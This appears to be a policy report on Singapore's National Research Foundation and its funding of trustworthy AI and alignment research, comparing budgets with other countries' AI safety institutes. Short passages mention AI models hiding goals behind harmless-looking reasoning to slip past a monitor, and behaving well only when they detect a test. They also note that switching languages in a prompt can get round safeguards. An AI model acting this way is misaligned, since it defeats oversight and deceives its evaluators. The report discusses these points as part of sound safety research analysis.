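# How outside observers judge Singapore's National Research Foundation as a funder of trustworthy AI

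## What the National Research Foundation pays for

The National Research Foundation (NRF), set up in 2006, is a department of Singapore's Prime Minister's Office. It administers the national research budget, which the government sets every five years in a Research, Innovation and Enterprise (RIE) plan. The two plans relevant to this report are RIE2025, which ran from April 2021 to March 2026, and RIE2030, which began in April 2026. The budget pays for research in many fields, from semiconductors to ageing. These include artificial intelligence, and some of the AI research is meant to make AI systems trustworthy.

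Observers abroad who write about Singapore and AI mostly judge the country as a whole. The NRF is one of several public bodies behind the country's reputation, so a verdict on "Singapore" applies to the NRF only if the NRF paid for the work in question.

*Trustworthy AI* is a broad label for work on robustness, fairness, privacy, explainability and safety. It includes, for example, a method that lets two banks train a fraud detector together without sharing their customers' records, and a check for bias in hiring software. *Alignment research* is narrower and aims to make AI systems, including ones more capable than today's, pursue the goals their developers and users intend. A typical question is whether a model that behaves well during testing will still behave well when nobody is testing it.

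The labels overlap, and official usage barely separates them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which came out of a 2025 meeting in Singapore, uses "safe AI" to mean AI that is "trustworthy, reliable, and secure". A budget for trustworthy AI could therefore include a lot of alignment research or none. An *AI safety institute* is a state-backed body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks, often focusing on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Singapore each have one.

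### From a five-year plan to a grant

The Research, Innovation and Enterprise Council must endorse each RIE plan. Senior Minister Lee Hsien Loong chairs the council, whose members include ministers and leaders from science and industry. The council endorsed RIE2030 on 5 December 2025. Lee announced a budget of S$37 billion over five years, or about 1% of GDP, the same day, according to the National Research Foundation's *Singapore unveils S$37 billion RIE2030 Plan to advance research and innovation* (2025). The RIE2025 budget was S$28 billion.

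The government then divides the sum. Since 2016 the plans have had four subject domains, which the Netherlands Enterprise Agency's *Singapore's AI Ecosystem* (2026) lists as manufacturing, health, urban solutions and the digital economy. The agency considers AI relevant to all four, but most of all to the digital economy. Ministries lead the domains, so although the NRF administers the budget, a policy ministry had the lead on what AI research was for under RIE2025. According to the Singapore government's *Research, Innovation and Enterprise 2025 Report*, the Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) led the domain that holds AI, quantum technology and digital trust, while the NRF shared the lead on programmes that cut across domains, such as academic research.

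The opening allocation for RIE2030, in rounded figures from the Singapore government's *Research, Innovation and Enterprise 2030 Plan*, looks like this:

| Part of the budget | S$ billion |
|---|---|
| Core capabilities in universities and the state research agency, A*STAR | 8.9 |
| Innovation and enterprise | 7.5 |
| Health domain | 4.7 |
| Talent | 3.5 |
| Manufacturing, trade and connectivity domain | 2.9 |
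| Urban solutions domain | 2.0 |
| Digital-economy domain (AI, quantum, digital trust and security) | 1.2 |
| Reserve and research infrastructure | 6.0 |

The S$37 billion is a planning figure, not a measure of spending. Officials commit the money gradually as programmes take shape. They have reserved S$5 billion for unforeseen needs, and the total may change.

The last step is awarding the grant. For a large programme, an agency typically picks a university to host a centre, which may then run its own calls for proposals from research teams. The NRF also funds individual researchers through fellowships and similar schemes, including a new postdoctoral award that covers a salary for up to four years.

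### The money for AI

The digital-economy domain gets 4% of the S$31 billion that the government has allocated so far, and AI shares that 4% with quantum computing and cybersecurity. Other parts of the budget also fund AI. Core capabilities includes a S$120 million programme on AI for scientific discovery, and health includes a medical AI model. The Singapore government estimates that about 7% of the RIE2025 budget went to initiatives explicitly linked to AI. That is roughly S$2 billion, though much of it must have gone to using AI in other fields.

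A narrower count includes only the two rounds of money that the government has labelled as public AI research. The first round came to over S$500 million between 2019 and 2023, according to The Star's *Singapore to invest RM3.3bil over five years to boost AI public research*. It probably includes the S$180 million top-up for fundamental research, translation and joint work with industry "to accelerate AI adoption" listed in Smart Nation's *National AI Strategy*.

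The second round, the National AI Research and Development Plan, provides over S$1 billion for the five years from 2025 to 2030. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, announced it on 24 January 2026. Spread evenly, the funding is about S$200 million a year, double the rate of the first round.

Official and press accounts differ slightly on where the S$1 billion comes from. The Singapore government says in one place that it was committed under RIE2030, while The Star reports that it draws on both RIE2025 and RIE2030. The Star's version fits the other facts better. The plan's funding period starts in 2025, before RIE2030 opened, and the government elsewhere lists the plan among the things RIE2025 funded, with spending to continue into RIE2030. Taking the whole sum from the digital-economy domain's S$1.2 billion would also leave very little for quantum and security.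 Adding the S$1 billion to the RIE2030 allocation, or to the 7% estimate for RIE2025, would therefore probably count some of the money twice.

What will it buy? The plan has three parts: fundamental research, applied research and talent. For the fundamental part the government will set up a small number of research centres of excellence in public institutions. MDDI's *Singapore Invests Over S$1 billion in National AI Research and Development Plan* (2026) gives four priority areas for them:

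- responsible AI
- resource-efficient AI, which needs less computing power and data
- emerging AI methodologies
- general-purpose AI

Responsible AI is the one closest to safety. MDDI's announcement gave no figure for it, so it is unclear how much of the S$1 billion will go to making AI trustworthy. The term's scope is also unclear. The Star explains it as designing systems that guard against malicious use, such as the production of harmful content. Malicious use is a safety problem, but a different one from alignment, which concerns what the model itself does. However, Teo wants the centres to work on "long-term, difficult questions" and to publish openly, which would suit alignment research if a centre's director chose to pursue it.

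In its May 2026 update to the national AI strategy, the Singapore government said it would invest in AI safety and security research partly through these centres, which it still described as forthcoming. RIE2030 has a separate programme on AI security inside the national cybersecurity research effort, covering attacks on AI systems and the use of AI in attacks and defences.

### The Digital Trust Centre grant

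The clearest case of the NRF paying for trustworthy AI is older and much smaller. On 14 July 2021 the NRF and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the agency that runs Singapore's AI governance and testing work, said they would invest S$50 million over five years in "digital trust capabilities". IMDA (2021) named three areas of focus, which were not mainly about AI: technologies that protect privacy while data is in use, decentralised digital identity, and testing and assurance for digital technologies in general.

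On 1 June 2022 Teo announced that Nanyang Technological University would host a new Digital Trust Centre, with S$50 million from IMDA and the NRF. This was the same five-year funding promised in 2021, so anyone who adds the two announcements together to get S$100 million for digital trust is counting one grant twice. The funders, the sum and the subjects all match, the launch report from Singapore's Economic Development Board (EDB) includes the earlier promise as background, and the centre cites a single grant.

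The Digital Trust Centre's funding probably runs until the end of September 2027. It was first announced in July 2021. According to the centre's *About Us*, it began only on 1 October 2022, and the centre's director, Lam Kwok Yan, speaks there of S$50 million "over the next five years". No official end date seems to be public, and research grants can always be extended without new money.

Less than a year remains of the centre's original five years of funding, and there is no sign yet of a renewal. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* cites the 2022 grant and no later one. In its RIE2030 plan, the Singapore government gives the centre a continuing role as a common platform to develop and test technologies for "safe and trustworthy AI", but does not state a sum for it. Most likely, the government intends to keep the centre going and has not announced the terms.

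In 2024 the government designated the centre as Singapore's AI safety institute. IMDA's *About Trust Technologies* lists four research areas for the new role: methods for testing AI models, safe design and deployment, checks on AI-generated content, and governance. The centre still has its earlier tasks of helping companies share data, bringing research to market and training 100 specialists in digital trust.

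The S$50 million is a poor measure of what Singapore spends on AI safety. It comes to S$10 million a year, and the two funders set it three years before the centre became a safety institute, mainly with privacy and identity in mind. The share that now goes to AI safety is not public, and neither is the split between IMDA and the NRF, so the NRF's contribution to AI safety through this grant could be quite small. The institute may also have other income, since IMDA works alongside it and has its own budget.

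### Who does what

The safety institute has two parent organisations, IMDA and the Digital Trust Centre. The Singapore AI Safety Institute describes IMDA as the lead agency, which develops baseline policy and deals with other governments and their institutes, while the Digital Trust Centre works with IMDA on the technical side. The NRF appears in that description only as a source of money.

The NRF funds research and leaves most of the public-facing work to others, such as IMDA, which builds testing tools. The best known is AI Verify, which IMDA developed with the data protection commission so that companies could check their own systems. IMDA staff also work on the international AI safety conferences that Singapore hosted in April 2025 and May 2026. The International Science Council (2026), a global body of scientific organisations, credited IMDA with driving governance and industry adoption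 when it described the institutions behind Singapore's AI.

MDDI sets AI policy, and the state's agreements with AI companies also fall under policy. Frontier Enterprise's *Nvidia boosts Singapore’s embodied AI capabilities* describes a memorandum of understanding backed by a commitment of over S$300 million from OpenAI to Singapore's AI ecosystem, six times the Digital Trust Centre grant. It covers applied AI, talent and wider access to the technology. The money comes from OpenAI, so it does not count as NRF spending.

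AI Singapore, the national AI research and talent programme, is closer to the NRF, which provides much of its funding. It has helped hundreds of organisations adopt AI and has built SEA-LION, a family of language models for Southeast Asian languages. The NRF works with MDDI on the programme. CNA's *NTU provost Christian Wolfrum appointed to lead Singapore's national AI programme* (2026) shows that the two commented jointly when Wolfrum, the provost of Nanyang Technological University, became its head in July 2026.

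Praise or criticism of "Singapore's model" may therefore apply to different agencies. Opinions of the country's voluntary governance guidelines, whether admiring or critical, are judgments of IMDA and MDDI, as are opinions of AI Verify and, for the most part, the conferences. The NRF is partly responsible for the safety institute's tests because it helped pay for the centre that does the technical work, though IMDA also funds the centre and leads the institute. The NRF is most directly responsible for the research that the universities and AI Singapore produce with its grants, and for whether the new centres for responsible AI do work that safety researchers elsewhere find useful. MDDI has had a large say in the priorities of this research too.

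## Budget comparisons with other countries

Governments rarely publish a figure for AI safety research, so outside observers mostly compare what each government gives its AI safety institute. For Singapore, that is the S$50 million Digital Trust Centre grant. These comparisons leave out the S$1 billion national research plan and the NRF's other grants, so they are only weak evidence about the NRF.

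### Two comparisons from 2024

The figures that other writers have reused come from a Brussels think tank, whose name in 2024 was the International Center for Future Generations. The Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* gives these sums:

| Body | Funding | What the sum covers |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Safety Institute | £100 million | Initial investment, with a promise to keep up yearly funding until 2030 |
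| US AI Safety Institute | US$10 million | 2024/25 |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million | Set-up money from existing budgets |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million | Five years, 2024–2029 |
| Singapore's Digital Trust Centre | S$50 million (US$37 million) | Set-up grant of 2022 |

The think tank did not know how much of Singapore's grant was left by 2024. It also warned that the Digital Trust Centre, like the EU AI Office, has a wider scope than most institutes and must balance safety against innovation and AI adoption. But it credited Singapore with quick results, because the country had already red-teamed a frontier model (attacked it to find its weaknesses) while other institutes were still setting up.

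The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, named Singapore in *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024) as one of four peers, with Britain, the EU and Canada, that had each announced more spending than the US. The group used the comparison to embarrass Congress into providing more money and was not assessing Singapore's research.

The claim is true of the totals, but the totals cover different lengths of time. Singapore's US$37 million over five years is about US$7.4 million a year, less than the US$10 million that the American institute received for one year. The Center for AI Policy partly conceded the point and called American funding "middling at best" on an annual basis. To make that comparison, the group had to assume that the EU's €46.5 million covered five years, because the EU had given no period.

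It also argued that safety funding should be proportional to a country's investment in AI. The US invests far more in AI than any other country with a safety institute, so by this standard US$10 million was very little. Singapore does much better. Its institute's annual funding was not far below America's, though the country ranked tenth in the world for private AI investment between 2013 and 2024, with US$7.27 billion, according to *Where Is Singapore's AI Regulation Headed?* in Issues in Science and Technology.

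### Newer budgets

Both comparisons are now out of date, mainly because of Britain. The British ministry for science and technology planned £66 million for the institute, now called the AI Security Institute, in 2025/26 and £60 million a year after that until 2029/30, enough to maintain its current operations (DSIT, 2025). In October 2026 the government added £120 million, half the £240 million planned for the last four of those years. Neither HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) nor Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) gives a period for the new money. Koopman also reports £40 million for a separate unit that will detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls.

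Britain also has a separate fund for alignment research. The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has raised over £27 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of this. Canada's institute agreed in 2025 to a C$1 million partnership with the British one on alignment research. At S$1.70 to the pound, £27 million is about S$46 million, nearly as much as the Digital Trust Centre grant. The total includes outside contributions, so it overstates what British taxpayers spend, and some of it may come from the institute's own budget. Singapore has no equivalent published figure for alignment funding.

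The US institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, received US$10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* (2026). A bill before Congress would provide US$20 million a year, though its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to US$100 million. Gates and Szakal (2026) told advisers to the centre's parent agency, in *NIST Budget Update*, that the administration's request for fiscal 2027 would raise the centre's budget from US$11 million to US$28 million.

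Canada may have doubled its funding commitment to the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute. The institute opened with C$50 million over five years, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024). *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (June 2026), from the federal industry department (ISED), promises C$50 million to expand the institute's work. It does not specify a period or whether this is in addition to the original sum, though the word "expand" suggests that it is.

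The €46.5 million seems to be the latest public figure for the EU AI Office, and it is an awkward comparison anyway because the office also enforces the EU's AI Act. South Korea has a record AI budget of 9.9 trillion won (US$6.7 billion) for 2026, according to MLex's *South Korea sets record AI budget, accelerates AI foundation-model development* (2025), but that covers AI projects of every kind, and the safety institute's share is unclear.

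Singapore's S$50 million is the oldest sum in the comparison. Britain and Canada have both announced new money since 2024, and Singapore has not.

### Spending per head

Because Singapore is small, comparing spending per resident is fairer than comparing totals. The S$50 million grant runs over five years, or S$10 million a year. Singapore has slightly more than 6 million residents, so the grant comes to about S$1.67 per resident per year.

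By the same calculation, Britain's £60 million a year comes to 87 pence for each of its about 69 million people, and Canada's C$10 million a year comes to 24 Canadian cents for each of its about 41 million. The table converts these amounts at rounded exchange rates of S$1.70 to the pound, S$0.93 to the Canadian dollar and S$1.30 to the US dollar. It leaves out the extra 2026 money, which has no stated period.

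| Country | S$ million a year | S$ per resident a year | Share of public AI money |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 102 | 1.48 | 12% |
| US | 13 | 0.04 | no comparable figure |
| Singapore | 10 | 1.67 | 2.5% |
| Canada | 9 | 0.23 | 2% |

Britain has by far the largest annual budget, and the other three are close together. Per person, Singapore rises from third to first, and the US falls to last.

The shares in the final column are based on a different pool of AI money for each country. Britain's £240 million is part of £2 billion for its AI action plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Canada's original C$50 million was part of a C$2.4 billion package in the 2024 budget, according to Law360's *Canada launches new Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. The 2026 promise is a similar share of a C$2.3 billion strategy. For Singapore, the nearest equivalent is the roughly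 S$2 billion that the government linked to AI under RIE2025, though the dates do not quite match. Singapore's share doubles to 5% if it is measured against the S$1 billion research plan instead.

A closer match for that plan is the AI budget of UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder. The UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* puts this at £1.6 billion over four years, or £400 million a year. That is about S$10 per resident a year, against S$33 in Singapore. Both countries also fund AI from other parts of their research budgets, so the exact ratio means little, but Singapore appears to spend about three times as much per head as Britain on public AI research in general, and roughly the same per head on its safety institute.

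The annual total is the best of the three measures for judging how much research a country is likely to contribute, because a good method for testing a model costs about the same to develop in a small country as in a large one, and anyone can use it afterwards. S$10 million a year does not pay for many specialists, since AI companies also want to hire them. Spending per head is better for judging effort. The share of a government's AI spending that goes to this research gives some idea of its priorities, although the share also rises if the government spends less on the rest of AI.

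### How fragile the ranking is

Singapore would probably not rank first per head if better data were available. The Digital Trust Centre also works on privacy and digital identity, so S$50 million is the most that this grant could have contributed to AI safety. Singapore would fall behind Britain if less than about nine-tenths of the grant went to safety, which is very likely given the centre's original subjects. If half went to safety, Singapore's figure would be S$0.83 per resident, still well above Canada's.

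Britain's extra £120 million, spread over the four years to 2029/30, would raise its spending to about S$2.20 per resident. Britain would overtake Singapore even if the government took ten years to spend the money. Canada would stay well behind, at about S$0.45, even if its second C$50 million is new money for another five years' work and is spent at the same time as the first.

Singapore's total spending on AI safety could also be higher than S$50 million, because IMDA may pay for some safety work from its own budget and the NRF may fund more through other grants.

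Timing also complicates the comparison. A set-up grant has to pay for hiring and equipment before it produces much research, while Britain's £60 million maintains an institute that already exists. Dividing by five also assumes that the centre spends the same amount each year, and it may well have spent more in some years than others.

The choice of what to count can greatly change a budget comparison. Congress gave the US standards agency, NIST, US$55 million for AI research and measurement in fiscal 2026, of which US$10 million was for the safety centre, according to the US House members' *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). Counting all of this work gives a figure more than five times as high as counting only the centre. Singapore's label "digital trust" is also broad, so a fair comparison would have to set the Digital Trust Centre's whole grant against the US$55 million, or only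 the part for safety work against the US$10 million.

The institutes also fund different kinds of work. Canada's funds academic projects through a research charity and government-directed projects through the National Research Council, according to ISED's *Question Period Note* (2025). The projects include work on deepfake detection and dialect bias, which only some people would count as safety.

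### What Singapore does not disclose

Better figures for Singapore would have to come from the government. In February 2026, He Ting Ru, an opposition member of parliament, asked how the S$1 billion would be divided between fundamental research, applied research and talent, and what principles would guide the division.

MDDI (2026) replied in writing on 24 February that "we generally do not disclose precise allocations". It explained that the government wants the flexibility to respond to new opportunities and changing needs. The government relies on "sound processes and relevant experts" to make the decisions, under the same governance system as similar research programmes.

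Flexibility is a reasonable argument against fixing allocations in advance. AI research changes quickly, and a ministry that had promised a fixed sum to each area in 2025 might now regret it. Published allocations also attract lobbying from whoever expects to lose money. But a government can publish a plan and still change it later. DSIT lists a yearly figure for the AI Security Institute through 2029/30 and warns on the same page that the numbers are only a guide, since it may move money between years or away from programmes that disappoint. Singapore already does this at a higher level, with its provisional division of the RIE2030 budget. The need for flexibility also doesn't explain why a government would withhold figures for money it has already spent.

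The missing figures could overturn any ranking. The plan's responsible AI priority might receive very little of the S$1 billion. If it received 5%, that would be S$50 million over five years, as much as the whole Digital Trust Centre grant. If it received 20%, Singapore would be spending several times as much per head as Britain's institute does, even counting the new British money.

Outsiders cannot tell which of these is closest to the truth, whether safety's share is growing as models become more capable, or whether money moves from fundamental to applied research during the plan. MDDI's "generally" allows for exceptions, and agencies do announce individual centres and calls for proposals. Adding those up would give a minimum for Singapore's spending on AI safety, but without the total for each area, nobody outside government would know how much spending was left out.

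## What kind of research the money supports

Observers often describe Singapore as funding AI testing and adoption rather than alignment research. Grant records are the best check on this description, and they mostly support it. The NRF funds some alignment research, but the known grants are small. More money goes to protecting AI systems from attack, keeping data private, and using AI in science and business.

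### The Robust AI Grand Challenge

In December 2022 AI Singapore launched a research competition with two defence bodies, the defence ministry's Future Systems and Technology Directorate and DSO National Laboratories. Teams had to propose vision systems for driverless cars that could recover at least 80% of their original accuracy after a physical attack. Such an attack changes what the camera sees, for example with stickers that make the car misread a road sign. A system that normally recognises 90% of objects would have to recognise at least 72% under attack.

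AI Singapore (2023) received seven proposals and chose three, each to receive up to S$4 million over three years. The competition covered three tasks: detecting objects, estimating depth from a pair of cameras, and labelling each part of an image. One team at Nanyang Technological University planned to keep changing the models a car uses, so that attackers never have a fixed target. A second team there planned to generate realistic road scenes with many kinds of attack, and to build defences that combine several camera views and types of sensor. The third team, at the National University of Singapore (NUS), proposed a neural network that adjusts its own behaviour during an attack.

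The three years should have ended around the middle of 2026. Near the end, evaluators were to decide which teams would receive a second stage of funding, up to S$5 million over two years, to adapt their methods for civilian and military use. The 80% target makes success fairly easy to measure, though the score will depend heavily on which attacks the evaluators try.

This is safety research but not alignment research, because the danger comes from an outside attacker. The NRF's share of the credit is also uncertain, since the 2023 announcement did not show how much of the grant money came from the defence side.

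### Grants for alignment

Alignment appears by name in a later competition. On 15 April 2025 AI Singapore invited technical researchers to team up with social scientists or humanities scholars on one of four themes: discrimination, copyright, social resilience and the control of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). "Alignment and safety" was one of three sub-themes under agents, and one of 12 in the whole call. AI Singapore's *AI Research-Governance Joint Grant Call 2025* (2025) capped funding at S$1.2 million per project over up to three years, of which at most S$900,000 could go to the technical side. AI Singapore planned to announce the awards in November 2025, for projects starting in January 2026.

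In *Embedding social values into AI decisions*, Jones describes one of the winners, a Singapore Management University project called VISTA. The NRF supports it through AI Singapore, according to the university's *External Research Grants*, so this is a clear case of the NRF funding alignment research. Project leader Zhiguang Cao wants to add a monitor to agents built on large language models. While the agent is still planning, the monitor would measure five traits: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-confidence and rationality. If the agent strayed outside acceptable limits, the system would correct the plan before the agent acted. It would also log every correction and let a person override it.

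Most current checks happen after an agent has made its decision, so earlier correction could prevent harm. But the monitor has to assess the agent from its partial decisions, so it could miss a model whose visible reasoning looks harmless while its actions serve some other goal, one of the problems alignment researchers worry about most. The project is also too young to judge by its results.

Another project at the university probably came from the same call, since its title resembles the social resilience theme. Its researchers will build a chatbot for elder care that handles Singlish and Singapore's other languages. They promise "value-aligned responses", which here mostly means responses that suit the local culture.

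Even ten grants of the maximum size for work on agents would total only S$12 million, the same amount the three driverless-car teams could receive. Britain's Alignment Project is larger, and the UK AI Security Institute announced the project's first 60 grants at once.

The Digital Trust Centre's awards cover older work. Its *Grant Calls* lists 17 projects. Judging by their titles, seven are about testing or improving the behaviour of AI models, including work on biased models, hallucinations, explanations of AI decisions and safeguards for large models. The other ten are mainly about privacy, digital identity and blockchain, with applications from preschool monitoring to ship fuel. None of the 17 has "alignment" in its title, though a project on verifying systems trained by reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) may be close to alignment research.

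Seven out of 17 is about 40%. If the money is split in the same proportion, Singapore falls well short of the 90% share it would need to match Britain's spending per head on its safety institute. However, the projects differ in size, and the centre has costs besides grants. The Singapore AI Safety Institute lists six of the projects as relevant to its own work. One of them concerns verifiable computation, which lets someone check that another computer did a calculation correctly, so the institute defines relevance fairly broadly.

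### Larger programmes

The S$120 million AI for Science programme, which is much bigger than any of these, funds the adoption of AI by scientists. Lee (2026) reported in *Singapore uses AI to hasten the discovery of recipes for next-gen semiconductors* that the NRF unveiled the programme's first eight projects on 16 June 2026. They include a materials laboratory, an agent that designs mRNA vaccines, and a system that predicts disease from blood counts.

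One of the eight projects, *AI for Program Reasoning*, bears directly on safety. It will receive S$10 million over four years to check whether software, including software written by AI, is correct and secure, according to *Imperial secures two major Singapore grants to drive AI innovation* (Johns, 2026). Cristian Cadar of Imperial College London and Abhik Roychoudhury of NUS lead it. To prove that a program is correct, researchers need a specification, a precise statement of what the program should do, and most software has none. The team hopes that AI agents can work out specifications from the code and accompanying text, then search automatically for a proof that the code meets them. It wants to apply this to software as widely used as the Linux kernel.

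Such a proof would hold no matter who or what wrote the code, so it could limit the damage from a coding model that made mistakes or inserted flaws on purpose. But it would show only that the code meets its specification, and an AI system that writes both could get both wrong. According to NUS Computing, Roychoudhury also holds a 2026 NRF Investigatorship, which funds ambitious individual research, for work on software built with AI agents. The NRF seems more committed to reliable software than to alignment.

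The table lists other grants to give a sense of scale. It draws on the sources above, the NUS AI Institute's *External Grants*, and *Funded Projects*, a list from the DeCLaRe Lab, a language-model research group in Singapore. The figures for the driverless-car teams and VISTA are upper limits.

| Project | Kind of work | S$ million | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for Program Reasoning | Verifying software | 10 | 4 |
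| AI for finding catalysts | Scientific discovery | 10 | 5 |
| More efficient language models | Capability | 4.99 | 3 |
| AI that helps people multitask | Mainly capability | 4.2 | 5 |
| Driverless-car vision, per team | Robustness | 4 | 3 |
| Removing personal data from trained models | Privacy | 2.6 | 5 |
| Testing methods that explain AI decisions | Explainability | 2 | – |
| VISTA | Alignment and monitoring | 1.2 | 3 |
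| Trustworthy language models for Singapore governance | Trustworthiness | 0.5 | 3 |

These projects are not a representative sample, and some are collaborations that divide the money among several groups. Still, the alignment project is among the least funded. DeCLaRe Lab has two AI Singapore grants, and the one for efficiency research is ten times as large as the other.

The newest scheme, the Research Translation Grant, puts still more weight on practical use. It will develop early-stage technologies from public research until private companies can invest in them, according to CNA's *Singapore steps up efforts to turn research into real-world impact* (2026). A privacy tool that banks would buy fits this scheme better than basic research on why models deceive their users, because that research may not lead to a product to sell.

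### What the testing work does

Much of Singapore's reputation for trustworthy AI comes from testing. AI Verify, launched in 2022, sets out 11 principles for judging an AI system, including transparency, safety, security and fairness. Its software runs technical tests for three of them: fairness, explainability and robustness. A fairness test might compare how often a hiring system rejects equally qualified men and women. The other principles depend more on how a company builds and manages its system, which software can't easily measure. AI Verify is voluntary, so developers can choose not to test their systems.

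Project Moonshot is a separate toolkit for large language models. It combines benchmarking, which scores a model's answers to a fixed set of questions, with automated red-teaming, in which software sends the model hostile prompts. IMDA's *Redefining AI Safety for a Multimodal and Multicultural World* gives the example of an AI tutor for science and mathematics. Tests with Moonshot showed that the tutor strayed outside its subject, as when a mathematics tutor answers a science question. This is useful for a school to know before it adopts the product, but such a test is very different from one of whether a frontier model would resist human control.

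Lee Gang, whose company ELGO AI worked with IMDA on another Moonshot trial, estimates that perhaps one AI provider in ten even asks how to evaluate a system properly. Lee sells AI services and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but if the estimate is roughly right, free tools have not yet made testing routine.

The Singapore AI Safety Institute studies problems that are harder for a single company to tackle. In one exercise, it worked with other countries' institutes to test models in ten languages, including Malay, Cantonese, Telugu and Kiswahili. According to GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*, the prompts covered violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, privacy and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Developers train and test models mostly in English, so a safeguard that works in English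 may fail in other languages. Mohan Kankanhalli, director of the NUS AI Institute, told IMDA that switching languages within a single prompt can also get past safeguards.

Multilingual tests are easy to get wrong. A model's offensive answer may come from errors in processing the language or, if it processed the words correctly, from errors about local norms. Lam Kwok Yan of the Digital Trust Centre therefore recommends testing cultural acceptability in a familiar language first, then in other languages. Testers often use one language model to grade another's answers, so the graders need checking too. The Singapore AI Safety Institute has worked with Canada's institute on whether such graders are consistent across languages.

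The Singapore AI Safety Institute and its South Korean counterpart gave AI agents 12 realistic tasks in areas such as customer service and office work, and checked whether they leaked sensitive data. The Singapore institute found that agents could complete a task and still mishandle the data. For example, an agent might answer a customer's question correctly but include another customer's details, and it would still pass a test that only scored the finished task.

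Twelve tasks are enough to show that such failures happen, but too few to estimate how often they would happen in ordinary use. The test also covered routine work, not agents that hide what they are doing. Agents are still a sensible subject. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026) reports that at a panel in February 2026, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio named agents as a key emerging risk because they can now work for long periods with access to passwords and the internet, which reduces human oversight.

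### How outsiders assess the research

The International Science Council, one of the few outside bodies to mention the NRF by name, credits it with "consistent funding". This comment is about the funding's reliability and doesn't address the kind of research it supports.

Jasper Verstappen's study for the Netherlands Enterprise Agency draws on interviews with academics, industry leaders and policy professionals, and on publication data from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory. Over the past decade, Singapore ranked 13th in the world for the number of papers on AI safety and 10th for citations of them, compared with 18th and 13th for AI research as a whole. Its higher rankings in safety suggest that Singapore does not neglect the subject.

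But the rankings are weak evidence about alignment. Software sorted the papers by title, abstract and keywords, and the label "AI safety" can cover a lot of work on robustness and fairness. The observatory also assigned papers to countries by the authors' institutions, so the rankings do not show who funded the research. Verstappen found eight AI research topics in which Singapore was among the top three countries. They include delivery routes, sentiment analysis, robot mapping and insects fitted with electronics, and none is mainly about safety.

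Verstappen concluded that Singapore focuses on research relevant to industry, because authors from companies were more common in these topics than in comparable ones. But in the seven computer science topics, the difference was only 10%. The comparison also covers each topic worldwide, including papers with no Singaporean author, so it does not measure how closely Singapore's own researchers work with companies. After Verstappen adjusted for the size of each topic, patents cited the computer science papers only half as often as papers in the field overall, which does not suggest unusually commercial research.

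Researchers told Verstappen in interviews that government funding was transparent and fairly easy to get, and one described the national strategy as "a direction, rather than steering". People who depend on public grants may be reluctant to criticise them. But if the researchers are right, a Singaporean academic with a good alignment proposal might well find support, and the small number of known projects may partly reflect a shortage of people who want to do this work. Verstappen also found that Singapore's main concerns are disinformation, scams and cyberattacks, which fits a portfolio with a lot of security and content work.

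Manoj Harjani is more critical in Issues in Science and Technology. Harjani first complains that debates about AI governance pay too much attention to accidental bias and too little to deliberate misuse or manipulation. This complaint is about the debate in general, and Singapore's research record is better than it might suggest. One of Harjani's examples is an attack that fools a driverless car, and AI Singapore had been funding defences against such attacks since 2023. RIE2030 also has its AI security programme.

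Harjani also criticises Singapore for having "assiduously avoided" the debate about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and for preferring problems it can deal with now. This criticism is harder to answer because the known grants fit it. VISTA is for today's agents, and the driverless-car work is for today's vision systems. The UK AI Security Institute funds alignment research partly because methods that work on current models may fail on more capable ones. A country that waits for those models may have little time to develop new methods.

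Concordia AI, a social enterprise with offices in Beijing and Singapore, takes a more favourable view. Its July 2025 survey, *State of AI Safety in Singapore*, argues that a small state can help shape safety norms even though global discussion centres on the few countries building the largest models, according to Concordia AI's *AI Governance in Singapore*. This claim about influence does not show whether the research budget is well spent. Concordia AI is also fairly close to its subject. Jonathan Lee, a co-author, used to work for the Singapore government, and staff from IMDA and AI Singapore joined the panel at the survey's presentation.

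### The case for specialising

Singapore has no frontier developer, and Verstappen's interviewees complained of limited computing power and of technology companies that pay far more than universities. A small country with these constraints could reasonably leave the most expensive research to others and work on what they are likely to neglect, such as testing in Southeast Asian languages. This testing needs people who know the languages and norms. Singapore has them, but a developer in California may see little commercial reason to hire them. Lam adds that Singapore has unusually rich data in fields such as shipping, aviation and finance, where general tests of a model are not enough.

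Most countries will also use AI that somebody else built. A*STAR's *Ethical and Trustworthy AI* raises the question of how to audit a system when its training data, internal settings and update history cannot be inspected. Good answers would help nearly every government, particularly in Singapore's region. In MDDI's *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*, Teo described the region as keen to adopt AI but still becoming aware of the extent of the risks.

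I find this convincing as a reason to fund testing, but less so as a reason to fund little alignment research. Outside tests can show that a model misbehaves without showing why or how to fix it, and a model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass them all. Alignment research also doesn't always require a frontier developer nearby. Researchers can run many experiments on models that anyone can download, and Cao designed VISTA to plug into existing agents. The S$10 million the NRF is spending on the search for catalysts would pay for eight projects of VISTA's maximum size.

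## Singapore's influence abroad

Singapore's best-known contribution to international AI safety is the Singapore Consensus, two reports on research priorities that came out of meetings it hosted in 2025 and 2026. The meetings brought American and Chinese researchers together with AI companies and government officials. It is much less clear whether the meetings changed what any company or government does.

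### The two meetings

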